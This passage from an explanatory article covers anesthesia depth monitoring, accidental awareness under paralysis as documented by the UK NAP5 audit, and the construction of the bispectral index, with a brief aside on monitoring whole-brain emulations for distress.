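# Anesthesia depth monitors, awareness during surgery, and the lessons for monitoring emulated brains

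## General anesthesia, paralysis and the problem of knowing who is conscious

General anesthesia is a reversible, drug-induced state that lets a patient undergo surgery without feeling it, remembering it or moving. Anesthetists want the patient unconscious throughout but cannot check this directly. Since the 1990s many have used depth-of-anesthesia monitors, which record the brain's electrical activity from the forehead and convert it into a single number that is high when a patient is awake and low under deep anesthesia. The number matters most when the patient has also received a paralyzing drug, because a paralyzed patient could be awake and unable to tell anyone.

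### The aims of anesthesia and the drugs that serve them

Pic Roca, Bazregarzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for modulating anesthesia delta oscillations using closed loop auditory stimulation*, list four components of the anesthetic state: loss of consciousness, absence of pain, lack of memory, and immobility. A high enough dose of a single anesthetic gas comes close to producing all four. But Enlund (2025), in *Be aware of minimum alveolar concentration (MAC), or beware of MAC*, notes that patients then wake slowly, and that even at high concentrations some still move or have a rise in pulse or blood pressure. Anesthetists therefore combine smaller doses of several drugs, which is called balanced anesthesia. According to *Perioperative Multimodal General Anesthesia Focusing on Specific CNS Targets*, the usual mixture is an opioid to block pain signals, injected propofol to cause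 unconsciousness, an inhaled ether to maintain it and produce amnesia, and a muscle relaxant to prevent movement.

Nociception is the transmission of signals from damaged tissue, and pain is the conscious experience of them. An unconscious patient has nociception without pain. The signals still travel up the spinal cord to the brain, though, and can rouse it, so a dose that kept the patient unconscious before the incision may be too small after it.

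Each drug has a separate effect, so one can fail while the others keep working. For example, the vaporizer that delivers the anesthetic can run empty while the muscle relaxant is still active. The muscle relaxants used in surgery, called neuromuscular blocking drugs, stop nerves from triggering muscles but do not affect consciousness or sensation. Anesthetists use them to make it easier to insert a breathing tube into the windpipe, to relax the abdominal wall, and to prevent movement where it could be disastrous, as when a clamp holds the head or the surgeon is working on the heart. The patient cannot breathe unaided, so a ventilator does it for them.

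Paralyzing drugs entered anesthetic practice in the 1940s. *Depth of Anaesthesia*, a tutorial from the world federation of anesthetists' societies (WFSA), recounts that before then an underdosed patient would pull away from the knife, so an anesthetist who saw no movement at the incision could safely assume that the patient was unaware. A paralyzed patient cannot pull away, speak, open an eye, or make any other voluntary movement, but the drug does not reduce pain or awareness.

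### Consciousness, connectedness, responsiveness and memory

The everyday term "under" conflates several conditions. Luppi, Cain and colleagues (2021), in *Mechanisms Underlying Disorders of Consciousness*, distinguish three of them using a scheme first developed for anesthesia. Consciousness is subjective experience of any kind. Connectedness is experience of the outside world. Responsiveness is purposeful behavior, such as squeezing a hand on request, but not reflexes such as jerking an arm back from a needle. Memory is a fourth, since a person can experience something and not remember it.

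Dreamers are conscious but disconnected, because their experiences don't include the bedroom or operating room around them. *Consciousness and responsiveness* (Boly, Sanders and colleagues, 2013) cites a study of 300 surgical patients in which 27% of those given propofol and 28% of those given the gas desflurane reported dreams. None of the dreamers described the surgery. Many of the dreams probably occurred as the patients were waking up, so the figures are weak evidence about the middle of an operation. *Foundations of Human Consciousness* provides better evidence. In this experiment, researchers gave healthy men propofol or another sedative, dexmedetomidine, until they stopped responding, then woke them abruptly and questioned them at once. Most had been having internal experiences. Ketamine, another anesthetic, produces disconnected experience more dramatically, often as vivid dreamlike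 states.

Sleep paralysis shows that a person can be connected to their surroundings without being responsive. The muscle paralysis of dreaming sleep persists briefly after waking, so the person perceives the room but cannot move. A patient who wakes during surgery under a neuromuscular blocking drug is in the same position. Brain scans and EEG suggest that some people with severe brain injuries are too. Luppi and colleagues estimate that roughly 15 to 20% of outwardly unresponsive patients may be covertly conscious.

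Patients can also respond during anesthesia without remembering it later. If a cuff keeps the paralyzing drug out of one forearm, some patients squeeze a hand on command, and few of them recall it afterwards. This is partly because many anesthetic drugs cause amnesia at concentrations well below those that suppress consciousness, as the American Society of Anesthesiologists notes in its *practice advisory for intraoperative awareness and brain function monitoring*. Anesthetists sometimes use this effect, giving a sedative after a suspected awakening in the hope of blocking the memory of it. Unconscious patients may also form implicit memories, which influence later behavior without any feeling of remembering, according to *General Anesthesia* (Bonhomme, Staquet and colleagues, 2019).

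The profession's standard term, intraoperative awareness, requires recall. Under the American Society of Anesthesiologists' definition, a patient who was conscious during the operation but forgot it did not have awareness. A trial that counts cases of awareness therefore counts only patients who remember being conscious.

Anesthetists also disagree about which of these conditions they should prevent. Chauhan and Khan (2026), in *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum*, describe the view that the goal is to prevent experience of the surgery, so a patient who dreams of something else has had a successful anesthetic. Boly and colleagues were sympathetic to this view, but they knew of no data comparing the psychological outcomes of patients who dream during surgery with those of patients who don't. When researchers have asked people which states they would accept, the answers have varied, and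 Bonhomme and colleagues report that the prospects of pain and recall matter most to them. Anyone who builds a monitor has to take a side, at least implicitly, because a perfect detector of consciousness would raise an alarm for a patient who was dreaming contentedly.

### Signs from the body

Anesthetists have had no direct sign of anesthetic depth, so they have watched the body for indirect ones. Pic Roca and colleagues list the traditional indicators: heart rate, blood pressure, breathing, the size and reactions of the pupils, tears, sweating, muscle tone and movement. Most of these reflect the activity of the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for exertion or danger and should become more active if a patient is awake and in pain.

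Movement is the most intuitive sign of consciousness, but paralysis prevents it. Even without paralysis, the spinal cord can produce a withdrawal movement in an unconscious patient. Stillness is also weak evidence of unconsciousness. Boly and colleagues note that patients who can answer a command during surgery rarely move spontaneously. Breathing stops being informative once a ventilator sets its rate.

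Heart rate, blood pressure and sweating can still change in a paralyzed patient because the paralyzing drug doesn't paralyze the heart, blood vessels or glands. But many things besides consciousness affect these signs. *Evaluation of the Adequacy of General Anesthesia in Cesarean Section* lists drugs that block adrenaline's effects, existing high blood pressure, blood loss, low oxygen, and the anesthetic gas isoflurane, which can itself speed up the heart. Enlund adds heart disease and anticholinergic drugs. Some of these factors produce signs that suggest consciousness in an unconscious patient. Others, especially drugs that block adrenaline, can hide those signs in a conscious patient, and some patients already take such drugs for a heart condition.

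Actual cases support this, though the evidence is thin. In *Retrospective analysis of cases of intraoperative awareness*, Deis, Schnetz and colleagues (2020) searched 647,009 records of general anesthesia from a Pittsburgh hospital group for cases that staff had flagged as recall during surgery. They found seven, and rated one as probable, four as possible and two as inconclusive. All seven patients had received a paralyzing drug. The highest heart rate reported for any of them was 100 beats per minute, at the upper edge of normal for a resting adult. In the probable case, a woman in her sixties undergoing orthopedic surgery after a fracture, the rate stayed between 55 and 75. Her experience was classified as both paralysis and pain, with distress.

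### Measuring the gas

When the anesthetic is a gas, anesthetists can use a more exact measure, the end-tidal concentration, which is the concentration of the gas in the last part of each exhaled breath. It comes close to the concentration in the blood leaving the lungs and, over time, to that in the brain. Anesthetists interpret it using the minimum alveolar concentration, or MAC, which the anesthesiologists Eger and Saidman introduced in the mid-1960s.

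The minimum alveolar concentration (MAC) of an anesthetic gas is the concentration at which half of patients make a purposeful movement in response to a painful stimulus, classically the first cut through the skin. Enlund, following other anesthetists, remarks that "median" would be a better word than "minimum". Anesthetists express other doses as fractions or multiples of MAC.

The definition of MAC does not refer to consciousness. Aranake, Mashour and Avidan (2013), in *Minimum alveolar concentration*, explain that anesthetic gases suppress movement largely through the spinal cord, but affect memory and consciousness through the brain. Researchers have since defined similar measures for other responses. MAC-awake is the concentration at which half of people stop responding to a spoken command. *Monitoring Anesthetic Brain States*, in Clinical Anesthesia Procedures, gives it as about one-third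 of MAC. Blocking the adrenaline response to pain takes about twice MAC.

These ratios explain why MAC works tolerably well as a safeguard even though it measures immobility rather than unconsciousness. A patient at 1 MAC is breathing about three times the concentration at which half of people stop responding to a voice. Aranake and colleagues judged that an alarm that sounds below 0.5 or 0.7 MAC could reduce awareness with recall, possibly as much as an alarm based on processed EEG.

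The margin is an average, however, and Enlund writes that individual requirements differ by up to 50% either side of the median, even among fairly fit and similar patients. A spoken command is also a mild stimulus, and a concentration at which a resting person does not respond to a voice may not keep the same person unconscious while a surgeon breaks their jaw. The concentration in the breath differs from that in the arteries by an amount that depends on how evenly the lungs match air to blood, which varies unpredictably. In the first hours, the concentration in the brain may still lag behind both. In total intravenous anesthesia, propofol replaces the gas, so there is no exhaled concentration to compare with MAC, and anesthetists rely on a computed estimate of how much drug has reached the brain.

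In the Pittsburgh woman's case, the low gas concentration did serve as a warning sign. Her end-tidal concentration ranged from 0.19 to 0.82 age-adjusted MAC, so at its lowest it was well under the usual MAC-awake. Her depth monitor never read above 55, and the target range for surgery is 40 to 60.

Enlund regards MAC as a tool for science more than for the clinic and warns against trusting a number on an "ever-so-seductive digital display". He prefers to watch how the patient responds, and to keep paralysis incomplete where possible so that the patient can respond. He also favors monitoring the EEG, because the brain is the organ the drugs are meant to act on. Commercial EEG monitors also show a number, which is presumably why he wants anesthetists to learn to read the raw waveform as well.

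### What EEG and EMG record

An electroencephalogram (EEG) is a record of small voltage differences between electrodes on the scalp. The signal comes from large populations of neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, whose currents rise and fall together, since a single neuron's signal is far too weak to register through the skull. Analysts sort the signal by frequency, from delta waves below about 4 cycles per second (hertz), through alpha at 8 to 13, to gamma above roughly 30. An alert person's EEG has small, fast, irregular waves. Under propofol and the common anesthetic gases, large, slow delta waves appear, along with an alpha rhythm over the front of the head. At very high doses, the trace is flat between bursts of activity.

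An electromyogram (EMG) records the electrical activity of muscles. The electrodes of a depth monitor sit directly over the forehead muscles, whose activity spans a wide band of frequencies and overlaps the fast end of the EEG. A tense brow can therefore add the kind of fast, irregular signal that an awake cortex produces. A neuromuscular blocking drug stops this muscle activity without affecting the cortex.

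Commercial depth monitors record from the forehead, which is free of hair and usually clear of the surgeon, and have no electrode toward the back of the head. Chauhan and Khan note that some of the more promising candidate signs of connectedness involve signals passing between the front and the back of the brain, and that detecting them takes at least one electrode toward the back.

### Asking afterwards

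Researchers usually find out whether a patient was conscious during surgery by asking them afterward. The standard method is the Brice interview, named after the first author of a 1970 study. Bektaş, Çakan and colleagues (2022), in *Detection method of intraoperative awareness*, give a modern version with six questions. The interviewer asks for the last thing the patient remembers before surgery, the first thing they remember after recovery, anything they remember in between, whether they dreamed, what was most unpleasant about the surgery, and whether they had problems going to sleep or recovering. The interviewer never asks outright whether the patient woke up. A panel of anesthetists then judges whether any reported memory came from the operation.

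Asking patients directly about awareness can reveal cases that a general question misses. Bektaş and colleagues randomly assigned 2,112 patients to two kinds of follow-up. One group of 1,086 answered the Brice questions within two hours of surgery and again at 24 hours. The other 1,026 were asked only at 24 hours, and only whether they were satisfied with the anesthetic. At the first interview, eleven patients in the Brice group reported remembering something, and the panel accepted seven of them as cases of awareness. No patient in the satisfaction group reported awareness, and the four who complained had all suffered nausea and vomiting. By 24 hours the Brice group's count had dropped from seven to four, and the difference between the groups at that point could have been due to chance.

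The three lost cases are hard to interpret. The patients may have forgotten, or their first answers may have been confused impressions of waking up. By contrast, in an earlier study that Bektaş and colleagues discuss, Sandin and colleagues found that some patients reported awareness only at a second or third interview, up to two weeks after surgery.

Cook and Pandit's *Protocol and methods of NAP5*, the methods chapter of a British national audit of awareness, reports that Brice studies usually find one to two cases per 1,000 patients. At that rate, the Pittsburgh records would contain about 650 to 1,300 cases, but Deis and colleagues found seven. Patients in the two settings differ, but hardly enough to explain a gap that large, so most of it must exist because nobody asked the Pittsburgh patients about awareness.

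Even careful interviews produce both false positives and false negatives. According to another WFSA tutorial, dreams can be mistaken for awareness. Some patients don't report an episode when first asked. Villafranca, Arenson and colleagues (2013), in *Case report*, describe one who put off mentioning an episode because it had not been distressing and seemed unimportant. The larger omission is patients who were conscious but formed no memory, whom no rewording of the questions can identify. Brice's original method went some way toward testing memory directly by playing particular sounds during anesthesia that patients might later recognize. Later versions dropped the sounds, according to *Detecting Awareness in Children*.

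### Whole-brain emulation

A whole-brain emulation is a computer simulation that reproduces the causal structure of a particular brain at a chosen level of detail, such as individual neurons. Nobody has built one of a human brain. If such a simulation could have experiences, it could presumably suffer, and some authors propose to protect it by monitoring its simulated neural states and intervening when they indicate distress. Its operators could inspect every simulated neuron, which is impossible with forehead electrodes, but they would still have to work out which patterns of activity amount to suffering.

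## NAP5: what patients reported after waking paralyzed

The Fifth National Audit Project (NAP5) attempted to collect every new report of awareness with recall made in the public hospitals of the United Kingdom and Ireland over one year. The Royal College of Anaesthetists ran it with the anesthetists' professional association and published the results in 2014. Nearly all the patients whose reports were judged credible had received a paralyzing drug.

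### Gathering and grading the reports

The Royal College of Anaesthetists' *Report and findings of the 5th National Audit Project* describes how all 329 UK hospital centers volunteered a local coordinator. These senior anesthetists looked for reports of awareness across their hospitals' departments, including psychiatric services, from June 2012 to May 2013. All 269 coordinators (some covered several hospitals) filed a return every month, even when they had nothing to report, and 108 of them had no cases all year.

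NAP5 counted reports from patients who said they had been aware when they expected to be unconscious and who had never told the health service before, regardless of when they had the operation. Nobody interviewed patients systematically, and 95% of the reports came from patients who raised the matter themselves.

A panel then met monthly to grade the reports. At least four members read each one, and a larger group, usually of 12 to 16, reviewed their verdict. The panel graded a report "certain or probable" if its details fitted awareness, especially where the anesthetic notes or an independent check supported it. It graded reports with less detail or less support "possible", and preferred to put doubtful reports in this category rather than exclude them. The panel saw only the coordinator's version of the medical records, so some detail was lost.

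Cook and Pandit list 300 graded reports in their chapter on the main findings. The panel rated 110 as certain or probable and 31 as possible, and most of the audit's analysis uses these 141. Another 70 were statements, often about operations long ago, with no surviving notes to check them against. The rest included awareness during sedation, drug errors, and reports too vague or too unlikely to accept.

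### The rates

To calculate rates from the reports, the organizers needed to know how many anesthetics hospitals give. UK hospitals filled in forms about the anesthetics they gave during one week of September 2013, and the organizers scaled the results up to a year.

| Group | Reports | Estimated anesthetics per year | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All general anesthetics | 141 | 2,766,600 | 1 in 19,600 | 1 in 16,700 to 23,450 |
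| With a neuromuscular blocking drug | 155 | 1,272,700 | 1 in 8,200 | 1 in 7,030 to 9,700 |
| Without one | 11 | about 1,494,000 | 1 in 135,900 | 1 in 78,600 to 299,000 |
| Cesarean section | 12 | 8,000 | 1 in 670 | 1 in 380 to 1,300 |

The second and third rows add up to more than 141 because they include drug errors and intensive care cases.

The uncertainty is wider than these intervals, which cover only chance variation in the number of reports, not errors in the survey or patients who never came forward. The rates also don't quite measure the risk from having an operation that year, because a quarter of the 141 patients reported the event a year or more after it happened.

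Pandit, Jonker and Nimmo report in *Neuromuscular blocking drugs* that patients had received a paralyzing drug in 107 of the 110 certain or probable cases of awareness (97%), whereas such drugs are used in 46% of all general anesthetics. They suggest that "unintended awareness during neuromuscular blockade" would be a better name for the problem.

In the table, reports are about 17 times as common with a paralyzing drug as without one. Paralysis probably does not raise the chance of waking nearly that much. When Sandin and colleagues interviewed 11,785 patients after surgery, they found awareness in 0.18% of those given a paralyzing drug and 0.10% of the others. Of the 14 paralyzed patients who remembered their operation, 11 had pain, anxiety or later symptoms. None of the four unparalyzed patients who remembered theirs had been anxious during it or had symptoms later. An unparalyzed patient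 who wakes can move, and the anesthetist can then give more anesthetic. A paralyzed patient is more likely to have an ordeal to report, which must account for some of the 17-fold difference.

The figure for cesarean section is the least certain. Bogod, Lucas and Plaat report in *AAGA in obstetric anaesthesia* (AAGA is accidental awareness during general anaesthesia) that about a third of the survey forms for obstetric general anesthetics lacked the necessary details. Using hospital statistics as the denominator lowers the rate to 1 in 920, which is still more than 20 times the overall rate.

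Caesarean sections under general anesthesia combine several risk factors for awareness. Most mothers stay awake with a spinal or epidural injection, so general anesthesia is mainly used in emergencies, often at night and often with a trainee in charge. Anesthetists have traditionally kept doses low to protect the baby and because relaxing the uterus increases bleeding. The surgeon may also cut within moments of the first injection of general anesthetic.

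### What it was like

Cook, Andrade and colleagues (2014), in *The 5th National Audit Project (NAP5) on accidental awareness during general anaesthesia*, found that 75% of episodes of awareness lasted less than five minutes. Even so, 51% of patients were distressed at the time (95% confidence interval 43 to 60%), and 41% suffered longer-term harm (33 to 50%).

In the audit's chapter on patient experiences, Pandit, Wang and Andrade tabulate what the 141 patients remembered. The most common memories were of being unable to move (42%) and being unable to communicate (41%), while 37% remembered hearing voices or other noise and 18% remembered pain. Among distressed patients, 67% were upset mainly by the paralysis, and only 11% by pain without paralysis.

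One elderly patient was moved into the operating room for knee surgery, and nobody turned on the anesthetic gas. The patient's blood pressure rose at the first cut, and the anesthetist turned the gas on. By then the patient had felt the knife and the flesh being pulled apart, and had tried and failed to shout and move. The patient later had flashbacks.

Another patient reported no pain and, even when asked directly, no sense of being paralyzed. They felt that only their brain and ears were still working, and compared the experience to lying in a crypt. They heard conversations, felt something being drawn along their leg, and then felt a painless incision. After the operation they had a psychotic episode and developed post-traumatic stress disorder.

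A third patient, who was young and having urgent abdominal surgery, felt paralysis and pain and wanted to ask for pain relief. But the patient knew that people are supposed to be paralyzed during surgery, was not greatly worried by it, and did not fear having another anesthetic.

Pandit, Wang and Andrade think the difference depends largely on what patients believe is happening to them. Some thought they were dying or would be paralyzed for life, and two thought they were already dead. Volunteers who expect to be paralyzed can tolerate it, although feeling unable to breathe still tends to distress them. The chapter therefore advises anesthetists who suspect that a patient is awake to explain and reassure aloud while they deepen the anesthetic, and rates this above trying to erase the memory with drugs. The evidence for this advice is a handful of individual cases. In one, an anesthetist who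 had just paralyzed an awake patient by mistake immediately said they knew what was wrong and could fix it, and the patient had flashbacks for only two or three days.

### Lasting harm

Distress during the episode was the best predictor of longer-term harm. Of 70 distressed patients, 55 (79%) later had moderate or severe effects, such as nightmares, flashbacks or a fear of future surgery, compared with two of the 68 who were not distressed (3%). The odds of these effects were about 121 times as high after a distressing episode.

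That ratio is probably inflated. The panel judged both distress and harm from the same report, sometimes made years later, and a person who has had flashbacks ever since is likely to describe the original event as terrible. The ratio could also be too low, because a patient who reported on the day of surgery might have developed symptoms afterwards.

Other features of the episode predicted harm less well. Moderate or severe harm occurred in 51% of patients who felt pain or paralysis and in 25% of those who only heard things or felt touch. The median estimate of the episode's length was three minutes among distressed patients and one minute among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

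Post-traumatic stress disorder combines persistent anxiety, reliving of the event, and avoidance of reminders of it, which for these patients can include hospitals and doctors. Estimates of how many people develop it after awareness range from 0 to 70%, with pooled figures of about 13 to 15%. The highest estimate comes from a study by Leslie and colleagues, in which five of seven patients with awareness had the disorder, compared with three of 25 matched patients without awareness. The comparison group helps separate the effects of awareness from those of major surgery, which is itself frightening, but seven patients are too few for a useful percentage.

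NAP5's 41% figure comes from patients who came forward. When researchers find aware patients by interviewing people after surgery, about a third describe pain or distress, compared with about half in NAP5, so patients who come forward seem to have had worse experiences than aware patients in general.

### How patients came to be awake

Two-thirds of the episodes happened before surgery began or after it ended. In *AAGA during induction of anaesthesia and transfer into theatre*, Palmer and Pandit trace many of the early ones to a gap between two anesthetics. The anesthetist usually starts with an injection that works within a minute or so and then wears off, and continues with a gas that takes time to build up in the brain. If the gas starts late or is set too low, the injected drug can wear off before enough gas has built up, while the paralyzing drug is still working.

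British practice adds another risk. Anesthetists there usually begin the anesthetic in a side room, then disconnect the patient for the move into the operating room, which takes 51 seconds on average and can take more than three minutes. In six cases someone forgot to turn on the vaporizer.

Many of the patients had undergone rapid sequence induction, in which the anesthetist paralyzes the patient almost immediately after the first injection to insert the breathing tube before stomach contents can reach the lungs. Anesthetists used it in 7.4% of general anesthetics but in 36% of the awareness cases at this stage. They used the sedative thiopental in 92% of those rapid inductions, compared with 33% of rapid inductions generally. Airway difficulty was another common factor, occurring in 21 cases. In several of them, the anesthetist kept trying to place the tube without giving more anesthetic,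 although the first dose was wearing off.

The audit counted 17 patients who suffered drug errors separately from the 141. Typically the anesthetist picked up the wrong syringe and gave a paralyzing drug to a patient who was fully awake. Cook, O'Connor and Mackay's chapter on these errors gives 60 seconds as the patients' median estimate of how long the experience lasted. Eleven were distressed, and seven (41%) had severe lasting effects, compared with 24% of the certain or probable cases. These patients had little or no anesthetic to blunt the experience, and their outcomes are the audit's clearest evidence that being paralyzed while awake does harm even without surgery.

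Modern anesthetics clear the brain within minutes, so if the anesthetist stops them at the end of an operation before the paralysis has worn off, the patient wakes unable to move. Palmer, O'Sullivan and Radcliffe, in the chapter on emergence, count 26 such cases, and 22 of these patients felt paralyzed. A nerve stimulator, which shows how well a muscle responds to small electric pulses in its nerve, would have revealed the remaining paralysis, but anesthetists used one in only six cases. The panel judged 23 of the 26 preventable. Lasting harm was milder in this group than after drug errors, perhaps because the paralysis soon passed.

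The remaining third of episodes took place during surgery. The panel found no explanation for a quarter of those, so it remains possible that some people need unusually large doses. Six of the 141 patients may have had an earlier episode of awareness.

### Why interviews find so many more

Cook and Pandit compare NAP5's rate of about 1 in 20,000 with the rate of about 1 in 600 from Brice interviews. They estimate that only one patient reports awareness for every 40 or so whom interviewers would find.

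The panel's strictness explains little of this gap. The audit team received 471 requests to file a report. Even if every one had been genuine, the rate would have been only about 1 in 6,000, a tenth of the interview figure, so most of the missing patients must never have reached the audit.

Some patients did not want to report their awareness. The episode may have seemed trivial, as it did to the patient Villafranca and colleagues described, or so frightening that the patient avoided the subject. Several people in NAP5 had avoided hospitals or anesthetics for decades. Bogod, Lucas and Plaat mention a woman who kept quiet for nearly 50 years because she did not want to get the anesthetist into trouble. Other patients told someone who did not pass the report on. In a study by Samuelsson and colleagues, 85% of patients with awareness had told somebody, but only half had told hospital staff,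 and a third of those who spoke up were met with skepticism.

Sandin and colleagues found six cases of awareness at their first interview, in the recovery room, seven more one to three days later, and five more after one to two weeks. Pandit, Wang and Andrade suggest that the memory of waking up in recovery, which makes more sense to the patient, at first blocks the earlier, stranger memory of being awake during surgery. Asking repeatedly may help patients recall it.

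Interviews can overcount awareness. Patients often misdate memories and may mistake a moment in the recovery room for one in surgery. In one American study, patients who had only sedation or a regional block reported awareness about as often as those who had a general anesthetic. Cook and Pandit note that many Brice studies do not explain how they decided which answers to accept, and they doubt that the interview deserves its status as the gold standard. But even if half of all interview cases were mistakes, the rate would still be more than ten times NAP5's.

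Later interview studies have still found much higher rates than NAP5. *Accidental awareness during general anaesthesia* (2018), a review, cites a rate of 1 in 800 from SNAP-1, a British survey that used structured interviews. That is about 25 times the NAP5 rate, and differences between countries cannot explain it because both studies drew on the same health service only a few years apart.

The main later study in obstetrics is DREAMY, in which Odor and colleagues (2021) questioned 3,115 women at 72 English hospitals three times over the 30 days after a general anesthetic. Twelve had certain, probable or possible awareness, a rate of 1 in 256, or 1 in 212 for cesarean section alone. The cesarean rate is about three times NAP5's, a much smaller gap than in surgery as a whole. Bogod, Lucas and Plaat had already noticed that the gap was narrower for mothers, and suggested that this was because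 an anesthetist routinely visits them after the birth, which makes it easy to mention awareness.

The newest estimates come from the 2022 trial by Bektaş and colleagues, which accepted seven cases of awareness soon after surgery (about 1 in 155) and four at 24 hours (about 1 in 270). With so few cases, both rates are imprecise, and neither clearly differs from those in the older interview studies.

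### Depth monitors in the audited cases

Six of the 141 patients (4.3%) had a depth monitor, which displayed the bispectral index in every case. In the chapter on monitoring, Pandit and Nimmo compare this with the 2.8% of all general anesthetics in which anesthetists used such monitors. At face value, the monitored patients were more likely to report awareness.

But anesthetists chose whom to monitor, and they were more likely to monitor patients who were already at higher risk of waking. They used the devices in 23.4% of cases that combined intravenous anesthesia with a paralyzing drug, 3.5% of those that combined gas with a paralyzing drug, and 1.1% of those with gas alone. Intravenous anesthesia with paralysis was the riskiest combination, accounting for 4.1% of general anesthetics but 15.3% of the awareness cases that could be classified.

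Comparisons within each technique look better for the monitors, but the numbers are tiny. Among the 18 aware patients who had received intravenous anesthesia and a paralyzing drug, two had a monitor, while about four would be expected at the usual rate of use. If monitors made no difference, a count of two or fewer would occur about one time in six. Among the 90 aware patients who had received gas and a paralyzing drug, three had a monitor (3.3%), almost exactly the usual proportion. Even within one technique, anesthetists may have reserved monitors for patients they were worried about. The audit also would not have included patients whom a monitor kept from waking.

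Three of the monitored patients remembered events from the main part of the anesthetic, although their charts showed index values within or below the recommended range of 40 to 60. Nine months after an abdominal operation, one of them repeated exactly what the surgeons had said about where to cut. His charted values had been in the 40s throughout.

Another was an elderly patient who needed urgent surgery for bleeding after a heart operation. The anesthetist deliberately kept the gas at about 0.4 to 0.6 MAC and used the index to guide the dose. Every charted index value was below 60, yet the patient woke during positioning and accurately recalled the staff's discussion. The index may have been wrong at that moment, and it had helped justify the low dose.

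Staff recorded the index only at intervals, so it could have risen briefly between entries. These cases therefore cannot show that the monitor missed anything.

Pandit and Nimmo judged that an alarm for low gas concentration would probably not have prevented 80 of the 110 certain or probable cases, mostly because the patient was receiving intravenous anesthesia or woke at the beginning or end of the anesthetic, when the gas was off. A depth monitor could in principle have helped with some of these, but only if the anesthetist had attached it before the first injection and kept watching it until the paralysis had worn off. Pandit and Nimmo found no support in the audit for monitoring every patient, and thought monitoring was most likely to benefit patients who receive both intravenous anesthesia and a paralyzing drug.

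## The bispectral index: how an EEG becomes one number

The bispectral index (BIS), shown on the monitors in the NAP5 cases, is the most studied depth index. Aspect Medical Systems, an American company, launched it in the 1990s, and Medtronic sells it today. Its designers first tried to predict whether a patient would move when the surgeon cut, the same event that defines MAC. *Data Driven Investigation of Bispectral Index Algorithm* (Lee, Ryu and colleagues, 2019) dates that version to 1992. But an opioid can suppress movement at doses that barely change the EEG, so the designers switched to predicting how a person responds to voice and touch. Lee and colleagues studied version 4.1, which dates from 2004.

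### From the forehead to a spectrum

The sensor is an adhesive strip with four electrodes that runs across the forehead to the temple. The monitor subtracts the voltage at one electrode from the voltage at another, which removes electrical noise that reaches both equally. Schuller and Ly (2025), in *Counting the waves*, explain that each electrode picks up activity from only the top few millimeters of a few square centimeters of cortex. Deeper structures that are essential for consciousness and the experience of pain, such as the thalamus, shape the cortical rhythms, but scalp electrodes cannot measure their signals directly. In an awake person, the recorded voltages are about 10 to 20 microvolts (millionths of a volt). Even at rest, the forehead muscles can produce a much larger signal than the brain does.

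The monitor samples the voltage about 256 times a second and filters out frequencies below about 0.5 hertz and above about 128. It then divides the signal into overlapping pieces about two seconds long, called epochs, and discards those with recognizable interference, such as a blink, a movement or the surgeon's electric cautery. Some interference gets through and can change the reading. Schuller and Ly mention a transformer in an operating table and the flutter of a warm-air blower. A separate indicator rates signal quality out of 100, and below 20 the monitor shows no index, according to Humphreys's 2024 lecture for anesthetists, *Making processed EEG work in perioperative practice*.

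Next, the monitor applies a Fourier transform, which expresses each epoch as a sum of sine waves of different frequencies. Each wave has an amplitude (its height) and a phase (its timing relative to the others). A wave's power is proportional to the square of its amplitude. The monitor adds up the power within each frequency band. It usually averages the results over the previous 20 to 30 seconds because a single two-second epoch gives an unreliable estimate.

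### The ingredients

For most of the product's history, anesthetists knew only roughly what the monitor did next. The manufacturer disclosed that the index combined a few quantities calculated from the EEG, but not how it weighted them. The table lists the main quantities as Lee and colleagues define them. The monitor displays the last two beside the index.

| Quantity | Definition |
|---|---|
| Burst suppression ratio | Percentage of the last 60 seconds in which the EEG was nearly flat (under 5 microvolts) |
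| Relative beta ratio | log₁₀ (power at 30–47 Hz ÷ power at 11–20 Hz) |
| SyncFastSlow | log₁₀ (bispectral power at 0.5–47 Hz ÷ bispectral power at 40–47 Hz) |
| Spectral edge frequency | Frequency below which 95% of the power between 0.5 and 30 Hz lies |
| EMG | Power at 70–110 Hz, in decibels |

The burst suppression ratio measures the flat stretches that appear between bursts of activity at very high doses. Analysts commonly count a stretch only if it lasts more than half a second, as *Propofol and sevoflurane induce distinct burst suppression patterns in rats* explains. A slow drift in the baseline voltage can hide a flat EEG from this test, so the monitor has a second detector, the QUAZI suppression index, whose formula the manufacturer never published.

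The relative beta ratio compares fast waves with medium ones. A value of 0 means the two bands have equal power, and −1 means the fast band has a tenth as much. Lee and colleagues cite an earlier fit by Morimoto and colleagues, who found that for readings above 60 the index was roughly 95 plus 20 times this ratio, so a ratio of 0 gives about 95 and a ratio of −1 gives about 75.

The bispectral index gets its name from SyncFastSlow, which uses bispectral analysis. Ordinary spectral analysis ignores phase, but bispectral analysis tests whether waves at different frequencies keep a fixed timing relative to each other. It multiplies the Fourier components at two frequencies by the complex conjugate of the component at the sum of those frequencies, then adds up the products over many epochs. The products largely cancel if the phases are unrelated and add up to a large total if they are locked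 together. The designers hoped this would detect changes in how groups of neurons coordinate that power alone might miss.

They needed several ingredients because no single one changes steadily from wakefulness to coma. As propofol takes effect, for example, fast activity briefly increases before the slow waves take over. *Advances in anesthesia technology are improving patient care, but many challenges remain* gives what was long the standard account, in which the relative beta ratio has most influence during light anesthesia, SyncFastSlow at surgical depth, and burst suppression at the deepest levels. Within each range the index is a weighted sum:

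BIS = constant + (weight 1 × quantity 1) + (weight 2 × quantity 2) + …

The weights change from one range to the next. Humphreys reports that at the bottom of the scale, once the EEG is flat at least half the time, the index is simply 50 minus half the burst suppression ratio. An EEG that is flat 60% of the time therefore gives 20, and a completely flat one gives 0.

### The delay

Averaging steadies the number but delays it. At the monitor's default settings, Lee and colleagues calculated the power in each band from 57 overlapping epochs spanning 30 seconds, and the bispectral values from 27 epochs spanning 15 seconds. The burst suppression ratio covers a minute. According to Humphreys, the display lags the brain by 15 to 30 seconds, but StatPearls (2024), an online medical reference, cites an observational study that measured delays of up to 104 seconds as patients went under anesthesia.

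Many of the episodes in NAP5 lasted only about a minute by the patients' own estimates, so an episode could end while the index was still rising. The delay also depends on whether anesthesia is deepening or lightening, because the weights differ between light and deep anesthesia. A delay measured while patients lose consciousness therefore doesn't show how quickly the monitor would respond to a patient who is waking.

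### What the designers fitted the index to

The designers collected EEGs from people whose state they had assessed, then used regression to find the weighted combination of quantities that best reproduced the assessments. A volunteer study published in 1997 gives the fullest account.

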